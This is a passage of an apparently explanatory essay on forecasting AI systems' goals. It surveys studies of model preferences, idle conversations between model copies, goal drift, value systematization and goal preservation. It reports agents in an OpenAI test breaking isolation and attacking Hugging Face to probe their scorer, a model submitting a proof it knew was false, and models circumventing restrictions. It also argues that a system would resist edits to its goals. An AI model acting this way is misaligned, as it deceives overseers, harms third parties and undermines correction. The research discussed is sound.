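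Nagel would have been easy to guess, because his essay is a standard reference on consciousness, but Fisher would have been hard to guess. Anthropic does not explain the interest in Fisher or count how often either name appeared, so the evidence is anecdotal. The remark about hoping for a question sounds like a wish, but the model learned to write from human conversations, in which an enthusiast would say the same thing at that point.

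Anthropic also studied the model's preferences more systematically, by making it choose between tasks. The researchers generated 3,600 tasks. Most resembled ordinary requests, but 430 were unusual, such as harmful requests and invitations to explore any topic. The model received two tasks at a time and completed the one it preferred. The researchers used these choices to rate each task with the system used for chess players. They ran 50 rounds like those of a Swiss chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar scores. If each task appeared once per round, this took 90,000 choices, whereas comparing every possible pair would have taken about 6.5 million.

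Another model then scored each task on seven qualities. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. Mythos Preview's ratings correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of the other Claude models tested, and only Mythos Preview had a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency.

The preferences were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the question. Ratings under most wordings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, but when the model was asked to pick the more helpful task, the correlation with its ordinary preferences was only 0.48. Someone who assumed that the model would prefer whatever it judged most helpful, because Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, would have got much of the order wrong. In one comparison, the model preferred designing an artwork about an animal's sensory world to designing a cheap water filter. In its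 reasoning, it described the filter as more useful and the artwork as captivating, and referred to Nagel.

Mythos Preview's favourite tasks also included inventing languages and civilisations, but it seems to have been drawn to their complexity and novelty rather than to these particular subjects. When the researchers varied the tasks, the model liked inventing music, mathematics or ecological systems just as much, and it was much less drawn to a language task that required only a simple list of words. A specific interest in languages and civilisations fit the first results, and it took a new test to show that this description was wrong, as it did with the agent that ran towards the end wall in CoinRun.

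Tastes like these may not last from one model to the next. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported a weak preference for easier tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so their results are not strictly comparable, but anyone extrapolating from Opus 4 would have expected the opposite of what Mythos Preview did. The aversion to causing harm did carry over. Opus 4 preferred doing nothing to 87.2 per cent of harmful tasks, and in the 2026 tests every model ranked schemes for revenge and sabotage at the bottom of its list. This aversion, which developers deliberately train, was easier to foresee than the taste for invented languages, which they probably never aimed for.

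### Two copies of one model in conversation

Anthropic also connected pairs of copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them only an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji (one conversation contained 2,725 spirals) or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations, "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

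The system card calls this "spiritual bliss" an unexpected attractor state. An attractor state is a theme or manner that a model's open-ended activity settles into from many starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls a "surreal night" reading transcripts that all followed much the same path.

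*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises an explanation proposed by the blogger Scott Alexander, that each copy slightly intensifies the tendencies it picks up from its partner. If every reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, effusiveness would double in about 7 turns and grow 17-fold in 30. This fits another of Anthropic's results. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually stopped after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but before the spiritual phase. The explanation accounts for the escalation, but not for why the copies began with consciousness rather than some other subject.

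In 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with 200 conversations for each of several models. The most common subject differed between them:

| Model | Most common subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The exchange as a performance | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

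The endings changed too. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32 per cent of its conversations in spiritual bliss, while models from the 4.5 generation onwards ended none that way. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations most often ended with an exchange of single emoji, and 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular discussion of why they could not end. A forecaster in May 2025 might reasonably have expected more capable Claude models to dwell even more on cosmic unity, and would have been wrong within a year.

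The subject changed less than the table suggests. Consciousness dominated fewer than 5 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations, but the uncertainty it discussed was mainly about its own experiences, a closely related subject. Anthropic, which considers this interest excessive, could partly explain it by using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. It often traced the model's statements of uncertainty to examples meant to teach its character, especially ones about whether it was conscious. Anthropic also writes, in its description of Claude's intended character, that Claude's moral status is uncertain. A careful reader of that document could have foreseen the subject, but probably not that it would dominate half of the model's idle conversations.

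The models showed little sign of a goal in these conversations. Some pairs invented a small project at the start and dropped it within a few turns. A system with a strong goal of its own might have used the time to pursue it, although two copies that can only exchange messages have few ways to pursue anything.

Mythos Preview also followed a regular pattern when a user repeatedly sent it only the word "hi". For about seven turns, the model was confused and remarked on the repetition. It then chose a form of entertainment, such as a serial story, and built it up over 50 to 100 turns, often to a climax at a round number, before its replies shrank to emoji. Someone who had seen several of these conversations could predict the pattern of the next one, but not its contents, which in one case included two ducks and a shelf of prime numbers with names such as Gerald and Maureen. The stories often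 touched on loneliness, but this may come from the situation more than from the model, since a story about someone who only ever says "hi" easily becomes one about loneliness.

### Eighteen runs without a task

A model in conversation is always responding to its partner. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the partner. He ran six models three times each and told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's last message in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. It could also store memories and write to a human operator, who replied briefly. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

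| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One of the o3 runs began with ant colonies. Some algorithms imitate the chemical trails ants use to mark good routes, and o3 designed a version with a second kind of trail that marks routes to avoid. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program it couldn't run, and found four bugs by reading the code. In another run, Claude Opus 4.1 started with the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

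In one run, Gemini tested whether it could predict its own actions. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability, but it started by rereading its stored description of itself. It then decided to predict only the general type of its next action, as a chess player might predict the result of a game instead of the moves.

Three of the six models showed the same pattern in all three of their runs. If each of the three patterns had been equally likely in every run, at least three models would have been this consistent only about 2 per cent of the time. However, Szeider had set the randomness of the models' word choice close to zero, so runs from the same prompt might be expected to resemble each other. Grok 4 still showed a different pattern in each run with the setting at exactly zero. The study was exploratory, and its categories came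 from the runs they describe, so new runs would be needed to test whether the table predicts anything.

No agent in the study asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session, though they could easily have asked by writing to the operator. But the runs lasted only ten cycles, and Szeider warns that longer ones might develop differently.

### Habits that survive a change of subject

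Ko and Geiping gave their models a subject, so only how they discussed it could vary. Pairs drawn from seven models, including some pairs of identical copies, debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The researchers used a standard program to convert each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly differences in how the models discussed it. When models debated their own copies, the debates of different models started in much the same place, then each model's debates moved towards their own region. This also happened when the models had no side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates with a different random seed.

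Their main measure of how distinct these regions are is weaker than it looks. For model A, the score is

S(A) = d² / w²

where d² is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and w² is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and their models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But d² already includes the scatter of both models' replies, so the score can never fall below 1. Two models with the same centre and the same scatter would score 2.

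The models' behaviour is better evidence. An AI judge scored every turn from 0 to 1 for traits such as agreement and flattery. In debates with copies of themselves, Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement and Grok 4.1 scored 0.12. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. In Anthropic's free conversations, the same Claude model had talked about the conversation more than about anything else. Anyone who read that result in April 2026 could have predicted Claude's higher score in June, which is a modest success for forecasting from observation.

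When different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards its partner's region. On a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way), GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku only 0.27. Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation. But the models' final replies shifted further in other directions (about 0.8 on the same scale) than towards the partner, so knowing where two models usually end up would not be enough to predict their debate. Forecasting an advanced system's preoccupations may also require knowing which other systems it will interact with.

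### What the prompt and the training text supply

The wording of an open-ended prompt can still suggest a subject. Szeider's prompt described each agent as designed for "continuous exploration", existing in cycles and writing private notes to itself. This made the agent's own unusual existence an obvious topic, and the agents took it up in 11 of the 18 runs. It would be useful to know how many would have done so after a plainer prompt.

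Models' statements about themselves are especially sensitive to context. Szeider asked the models to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). After its own runs, Grok 4 rated itself 1. When Szeider presented Claude Sonnet 4's runs to it as its own history, its average rating was 9.3. Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems, found that small changes to the prompt could make Claude Opus 4 declare itself a person or dismiss the idea.

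Stated preferences shift in the same way. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to choose between an improvement in its circumstances and saving a user a few hours of work. It chose the improvement 47 per cent of the time when asked plainly, 80 per cent when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90 per cent when a note said that training might have taught models to undervalue their own welfare. The models tested ranked in the same order under every wording, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than any single figure.

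The difficulty remains with newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model's view of its circumstances as stable and mildly positive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41 per cent, but gave between 15 and 35 per cent after reading a draft of the system card and other internal documents. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that an earlier model answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. If he is right, those answers are evidence about the training more than about any preference.

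Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible source of all the behaviour he saw. People have written a great deal about machines that wonder whether they are conscious, and a model that is told it is an AI without a task can draw on that writing. But the six models were presumably trained on much of the same public text, yet GPT-5 and o3 worked on ant colonies and note-keeping systems. Later training probably explains much of that difference. Szeider suggests that OpenAI's models have a strong bias towards completing tasks, which is a reasonable guess, but his study could not test it.

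### Agents preoccupied with their scorer

A preoccupation can also appear when a model has an impossible task. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although the test was meant to isolate them, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Redwood Research and the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They also believed, incorrectly, that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so an answer alone would not have seemed enough.

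The mathematics system could easily end up in a similar position if someone gave it a false theorem by mistake. Anthropic did this while training Claude Opus 4. In its private reasoning, the model found a counterexample to an inequality it was supposed to prove and considered telling the user, but it submitted a plausible-looking proof instead.

Researchers had foreseen the general direction of the agents' behaviour. Kokotajlo's six hypotheses about what a trained system might pursue included reward, and learning how a test is scored obviously helps an agent pass it. It was harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate for days. One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence.

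This behaviour is the hardest of those described here to dismiss as a habit of speech. The agents kept the same aim over several days and changed their methods when one failed. Their final goal is less clear. Some agents risked failing their task to gather information for others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do. A few of them may have thought they had nothing to lose because they already expected to be disqualified. The investigators also found that the agents were generally inclined to help other agents. They inferred these motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete, and they had only six days at OpenAI to study it.

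Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases, the model tried to get around a restriction or gain access to something illegitimately, and Anthropic judged that these attempts were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. But a model would have behaved the same way if finishing the task also served a goal of its own.

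## How goals may change as a system learns and reflects

Even if the engineers knew for certain that the mathematics system's final goal is to prove true theorems, they could not be sure it would have the same goal next year. By then it will have learned more mathematics, it may have noticed conflicts among its aims, and it may be able to edit its own weights. Any of these could change its goal.

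### When the categories change

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. If its goal refers to those things and it adopts a better description that leaves them out, it has to work out what the goal now means. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries.

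Something similar could happen to the mathematics system. It might begin by treating "true" and "provable from the usual axioms" as the same thing, then learn that those axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. It could then reasonably interpret its old goal as deriving whatever follows from the accepted axioms or as looking for new axioms that settle the open questions, and the two interpretations lead to different research.

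De Blanc proposed a way to translate an agent's goals automatically from an old model of the world to a new one. A utility function U gives each state in the old model a value. The method looks for a map φ that matches each new state with the old state it most resembles. The new state s then gets the value of its old counterpart, U(φ(s)). If φ divides a new state between several old ones, the agent averages their values.

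His test case is an agent in a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, it can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so position 4 has value 1 and the others have value 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. Here are two ways to translate the goal:

| New position | Old counterpart if the ends match | Value | Old counterpart if steps from the left match | Value |
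|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | none | 0 |

De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should go to the new right end, but grants that, "stretching plausibility a bit", it might stop one step short. Stopping there would be correct if, for example, the designers had wanted the agent next to a charging point three steps from the left wall. The utility function specifies only that position 4 is good, not why.

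His method chooses the translation that matches the ends. It searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, and scores each pair by how closely the two models' predictions match. The program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It also checks whether both models predict the same observations for the agent. Counting steps from the left fails this check, because the agent could see the right end from position 4 in the old model but not from position 4 in the new one.

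A precise goal can also become less precise when it is translated. The best map from ten searches divided the new middle position about equally between the old positions 2 and 3. If the original goal were to stand at position 2, the new position 2 would have value 1 and the middle position about 0.5, even though the agent never wanted to be halfway there.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. To use it, a forecaster would also need to know the new ontology, which a more capable system is likely to discover before people do. But a goal about the agent's own inputs, such as receiving the checker's signal of acceptance, needs no translation as long as the inputs stay the same. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent. For the mathematics system, the goal of truth, which its engineers want, is therefore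 harder to project into the future than the goal of getting the checker's acceptance, which they fear.

### Making conflicting aims consistent

A system's goals could change even if its beliefs about the world stayed the same. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His human example is someone who values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian and cares above all about total welfare. This person now values honesty only as a means to that end, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

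In Ngo's account, an agent that systematises its values trades off simplicity against conservatism, which means preserving the values it already has. Several simple values may fit the old ones about equally well, so the result can depend on which conflict the agent resolves first. Suppose the mathematics system can publish a general theorem, a short proof or a readable explanation. It prefers general to short, short to readable, and readable to general, so it can't keep all three preferences and rank the options consistently. If it settles the first two preferences and keeps them, the general theorem ranks first and it must drop the third. If it starts with the last two, the short proof ranks first.

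Ngo's examples suggest that larger aims could work the same way. He writes that an AI might combine obedience and human morality into the goal of doing what a human would have wanted in some idealised setting, or combine obedience and appearing trustworthy into the goal of getting high reward. An AI that began with all three values could form either goal. With the first, it would have reason to stop trying to appear more trustworthy than it is, since an idealised human would not want that. With the second, it would behave morally only where this was rewarded. Ngo also suggests that when an agent has simplified all its values but one, the remaining value looks disproportionately complex, and further training might remove it.

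To predict the outcome, a forecaster would therefore need to know both the system's values and the situations that will bring them into conflict. Ngo thinks an unfamiliar situation might start the process. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but only thinks seriously about what to do with power after winning the election. If an AI did the same, a forecaster could correctly identify its values in tests before its release and still predict the outcome poorly.

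A commenter objected that an agent which cares about three things has no reason to replace them with a simpler, broader value. It might use the new value as a shortcut, but it would keep checking the shortcut against the original three. Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to preserve. Someone committed to two rules may have no procedure for cases where they conflict, or no settled view of what counts as a lie, and the new value supplies the missing answers.

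The objection seems right about values that already give clear answers. To adapt the commenter's example, a person who wants a gear to turn once a minute need not change their mind on learning what the rest of the machine does. But Ngo's reply seems right about vague values. The mathematics system's honesty about gaps in its proofs could be a vague value, because mathematicians routinely omit steps and disagree about which omissions matter. If this distinction holds, a forecaster should expect a system's clearly defined aims to last longer than its vague ones.

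Nobody knows how strongly AI systems will tend to systematise their values. Ngo calls his account very speculative. He expects early advanced systems to systematise less than humans do, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more. Even humans rarely try to make their taste in food consistent. Training could also narrow a value. A system that wanted resources in general might come to want only money if money were the only resource in its later training.

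### Protecting a goal or rewriting it

An agent that can edit itself could choose its future goals. Bostrom argues that it would usually keep its present ones, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He builds on two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems will show "basic drives", including one to preserve their own goals, unless someone explicitly counteracts those drives.

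Suppose the mathematics system's goal is to prove true theorems, and it expects to prove 1,000 next year. It considers changing its goal to getting proofs accepted by the checker. It predicts that it would then prove 600 true theorems and get another 600 false statements accepted by exploiting a bug. The edited system would count 1,200 successes, but the present system judges the edit by its current goal, and the edit would result in 400 fewer true theorems. It should therefore refuse the edit and try to stop anyone else from making it.

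Bostrom lists exceptions in which an agent might change its goals. If others can inspect its goals, it might change them to become a more trustworthy partner. It might also change them because others have preferences about them, or because it wants to be the kind of agent that has certain values. It might delete part of a goal that takes a lot of storage and will hardly ever affect a decision. Humans also change their values for less calculated reasons. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it.

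Menezes (2016) reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. He imagines a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. After n steps, its utility is 100 − n if the tiles are in order and −n if they are not. In his example, the program can solve the puzzle in two steps, for a utility of 98. But if it can replace its utility function with one that always returns infinity, it can exceed 98 without ordering the tiles. No further action could improve on infinity, so the program does nothing more.

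Menezes argues that no protection would prevent this for long, since a superintelligence could by definition defeat any safeguard a human designed. He makes an exception for systems that arise by evolution, because natural selection removes those that stop trying to persist. He also draws the odd conclusion that better safeguards make a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it would stay active longer before finding a way to rewrite its utility function.

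The two arguments differ over which utility function the agent uses to judge an edit to that function. Bostrom's agent uses its current one. If Menezes's program did the same, and the edit took one step, it would value the edit at −1 because the tiles would still be unordered, so it would solve the puzzle instead. Menezes assumes that the program wants its utility function to return a high number, whatever the function is. Being able to defeat a safeguard does not give an agent a reason to do so, and an agent that wants ordered tiles has no such reason.

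Some trained systems might nevertheless resemble Menezes's program. Kokotajlo thought a system could learn to want only a high reward. Such a system could gain by changing how the reward is calculated. It might not become inert, though, because if it wanted high rewards for as long as possible, it would have a reason to protect the computer that stored them. So whether a goal is likely to last depends partly on what the goal is, and the engineers can't assume it will last until they know whether the system wants truth or reward.

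### Consistent preferences and inconsistent failures

These arguments about reflection and self-modification assume that a system has goals definite enough to reconcile or protect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have such goals. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then presented the outcomes in pairs to 23 models and asked which one each model preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

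To turn the choices into a ranking, they assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of averages and variances predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

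Larger models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Models' rankings also became more alike as the models became more capable, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training text. If that continues, current models could be a useful guide to the preferences of later ones.

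Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models choose to keep their values. They added outcomes in which the model would later reverse one of its preferences, and found that larger models were less inclined to choose reversals of strong preferences. This fits Bostrom's argument but is weak evidence for it, because the models only chose between written options. The researchers did not claim that any model actively resists changes to its values.

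The method also hides some inconsistency. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between them. A coherent ranking can also be unstable. Anthropic found that a plain question and a question from its model welfare team produced very different preferences in the same model.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures. They asked whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

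error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the average squared error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a bias² of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its error-incoherence is 1. Both systems have an average squared error of 9. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula that works with probabilities.

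The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into halves by length of reasoning, the longer half was much more incoherent, though about as accurate. The pattern therefore wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

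As Qwen3 models became larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more coherent, while those on the hardest questions stayed as incoherent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.67, even though both kinds of error shrank.

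Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only in part. Most of their tasks had a known right answer, so varied answers may reflect guessing, as they would for a student on a hard exam, rather than unstable goals. They also believe that their tasks rewarded what the designers intended, and they worry that bias would dominate as models improve if the reward were badly specified. For example, if the mathematics system had learned to exploit a bug in the checker, it would do so more consistently as it became more skilled.

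The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers to simple questions and pooled many of them. Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's attempts differ, a variation that pooling largely removes. In one of their experiments, averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. A model can thus rank outcomes consistently and still carry out long tasks erratically, just as a weak chess player can want to win every game but lose each one through a different mistake. A forecaster who knew the ranking could predict the model's short, simple choices fairly well, but would be less sure what it would do over a thousand steps.

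### Goals that slip during a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models keep to one goal throughout a long task. They put the models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but never contained an instruction to switch. The researchers measured goal drift as the drop in the proportion of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal, compared with when there was no such pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent would be a drift of 0.2.

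When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Drift was much lower when the instructions said the stated goal was the agent's only goal. With those instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

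Newer models did better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and several models from 2025, and only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably over 30 steps. Other models then took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they started from scratch, continued the drift. Across several such tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

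In some of these tests, the models seemed to know the right goal but did not fully pursue it. In one, the agent had to reduce emissions to a threshold and then switch to maximising profits. Many models that took over after the switch put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the low-emission shares the fund already held. It was also hard to predict which models would resist drift. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following its original instructions when a user directly contradicted them, yet it was one of the models that continued another agent's drift.

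These experiments concern goals assigned in the instructions, so they do not show that a model's final goals changed. Goals learned in training may even cause some of the drift by making certain instructions harder to follow. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that when two values conflicted, programming agents were much more likely to break instructions favoring one value than instructions favoring the other. Likely factors include how well an instruction fits the model's values, outside pressure, and the accumulated record of the task.

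Drift can also occur without a competing goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two such cases. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the agent later works with. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent has lost track of which object it refers to. The mathematics system might forget that it was supposed to prove a theorem, or it might remember but prove the theorem about the wrong function. These failures would need different remedies, and neither would show that the system had stopped caring about truth.

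A change of direction may also be sensible. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), researchers still have no standard criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation. The researchers who ran the investment simulation avoided this difficulty by listing in advance which shares served which goal. If the mathematics system put aside its assigned theorem and spent a month developing a new branch of algebra, its engineers would have no such list for judging whether it had drifted or had found the best route to the proof.

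## What a creative intelligence would think about

If the mathematics system invented a new branch of algebra, its engineers could not have described it in detail beforehand, because that would have meant inventing it themselves. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used this point to argue against Marx and others who claimed to know the laws of history. The argument applies to any mind that makes discoveries and acts on them, so it also limits what people can know about an advanced AI's future thoughts.

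### What nobody can know in advance

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, quotes Popper's summary of the argument. It begins with these three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

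The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended that step by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", which he found convincing but did not regard as a logical proof. He believed he also had a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports his claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. The engineers want to predict another mind's results, which they could do by running a copy ahead of it. Popper's remark would still hold, because once they had read the copy's proof, they would know it today.

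McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who wrongly predicted that a growing population would soon face mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, but that knowledge did not change their desire to eat. A forecaster who trusted them to find some way of feeding themselves, without knowing how, would have done better than Malthus. That forecaster would be like the amateur who expects the chess program to win but can't foresee its moves.

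Popper's argument therefore rules out knowing in advance what a mind will discover, but it does not rule out knowing the mind's motive in advance. People can also guess what the discovery will be. An engineer can guess that the system will prove a particular conjecture, but can be certain of this only if already certain that the conjecture is true.

The argument also leaves room for predicting the field and the pace of discovery. Popper accepted conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Suppose the system has proved 5 per cent of the open conjectures in each earlier batch. If the engineers give it 1,000 similar conjectures in number theory, they can expect about 50 proofs without knowing which conjectures it will prove. Popper warned, however, that a trend can change when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because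 the solar system, unlike a mind that keeps learning, is isolated and repeats itself.

It is also harder to predict which field an AI will work in when it chooses its own subject. In 1890, nobody could have foreseen that some physicists would work on quantum computing, because the field depends on two later discoveries. Some fields might still be predictable. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argues that all problem-solvers face limits on space, time and materials, so even aliens would need ways to represent objects, causes and goals. Minsky calls his arguments very weak, but they make it plausible that almost any advanced mind would have some use for arithmetic.

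A forecast can also change what it describes. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. An AI that had read forecasts about AI could also act to fulfil them or prove them wrong. It might do this without intending to, since the models that read stories about well-behaved AIs made better choices afterwards.

### Surprises that an observer can appreciate

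People often recognise a good idea that they could not have predicted. In *Lawful Creativity*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains this by distinguishing two ways of ranking ideas. An observer's preference ordering ranks ideas by how good they are, and the search ordering ranks them by how soon the observer would think of trying them. A creative surprise is an idea that ranks high in the preference ordering and low in the search ordering.

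His example is an engineer who has never heard of the internal combustion engine and is 99.99 per cent sure that a good vehicle should not be on fire. In information theory, reporting an event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so reporting an exception to this rule takes about 13.3 bits, or 14 when rounded up to whole bits. The engineer would therefore be very late to consider designs with burning fuel. A car would surprise the engineer, who could still see at once that it is a good vehicle because it moves people quickly.

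Surprise alone does not make something creative, since a particular series of 20 coin tosses takes 20 bits to report and is not creative. Psychologists usually make a similar distinction, and Gabora (2011), in *If Experts Converge on the Same Answer are they Less Creative*, describes the standard view as requiring both originality and appropriateness.

Creativity in this sense depends on the observer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that a mind that searched possible solutions in a perfect order would never find any solution creative, although its solutions would seem very creative to everyone else. Work by an advanced system that looks inspired to people might be routine for the system.

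The engineers share at least one standard with the mathematics system. If it proves a famous conjecture by an odd route through knot theory, they can check the proof. But if it spends its free week writing 400 pages of definitions and proves nothing anyone has asked about, it might be developing a theory that is beautiful by its own standard, or it might have picked up a meaningless habit in training, as OpenAI's models did with goblins. The engineers would be surprised either way, but they could not tell whether the work was good.

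The engineers could still look for signs of design. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a giant alien machine containing superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, and that the builders were highly intelligent, without knowing what the electricity was for. In the 400 pages, the engineers could check whether early definitions make later arguments shorter, and whether the system went back to correct mistakes. These signs would show that the work was organised, but not why the system had done it.

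### Goals as ideas

Yudkowsky's account needs a standard for judging the new idea better than the old ones. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, argues that a creative mind can revise its standards too. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he applies Popper's theory of knowledge to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do.

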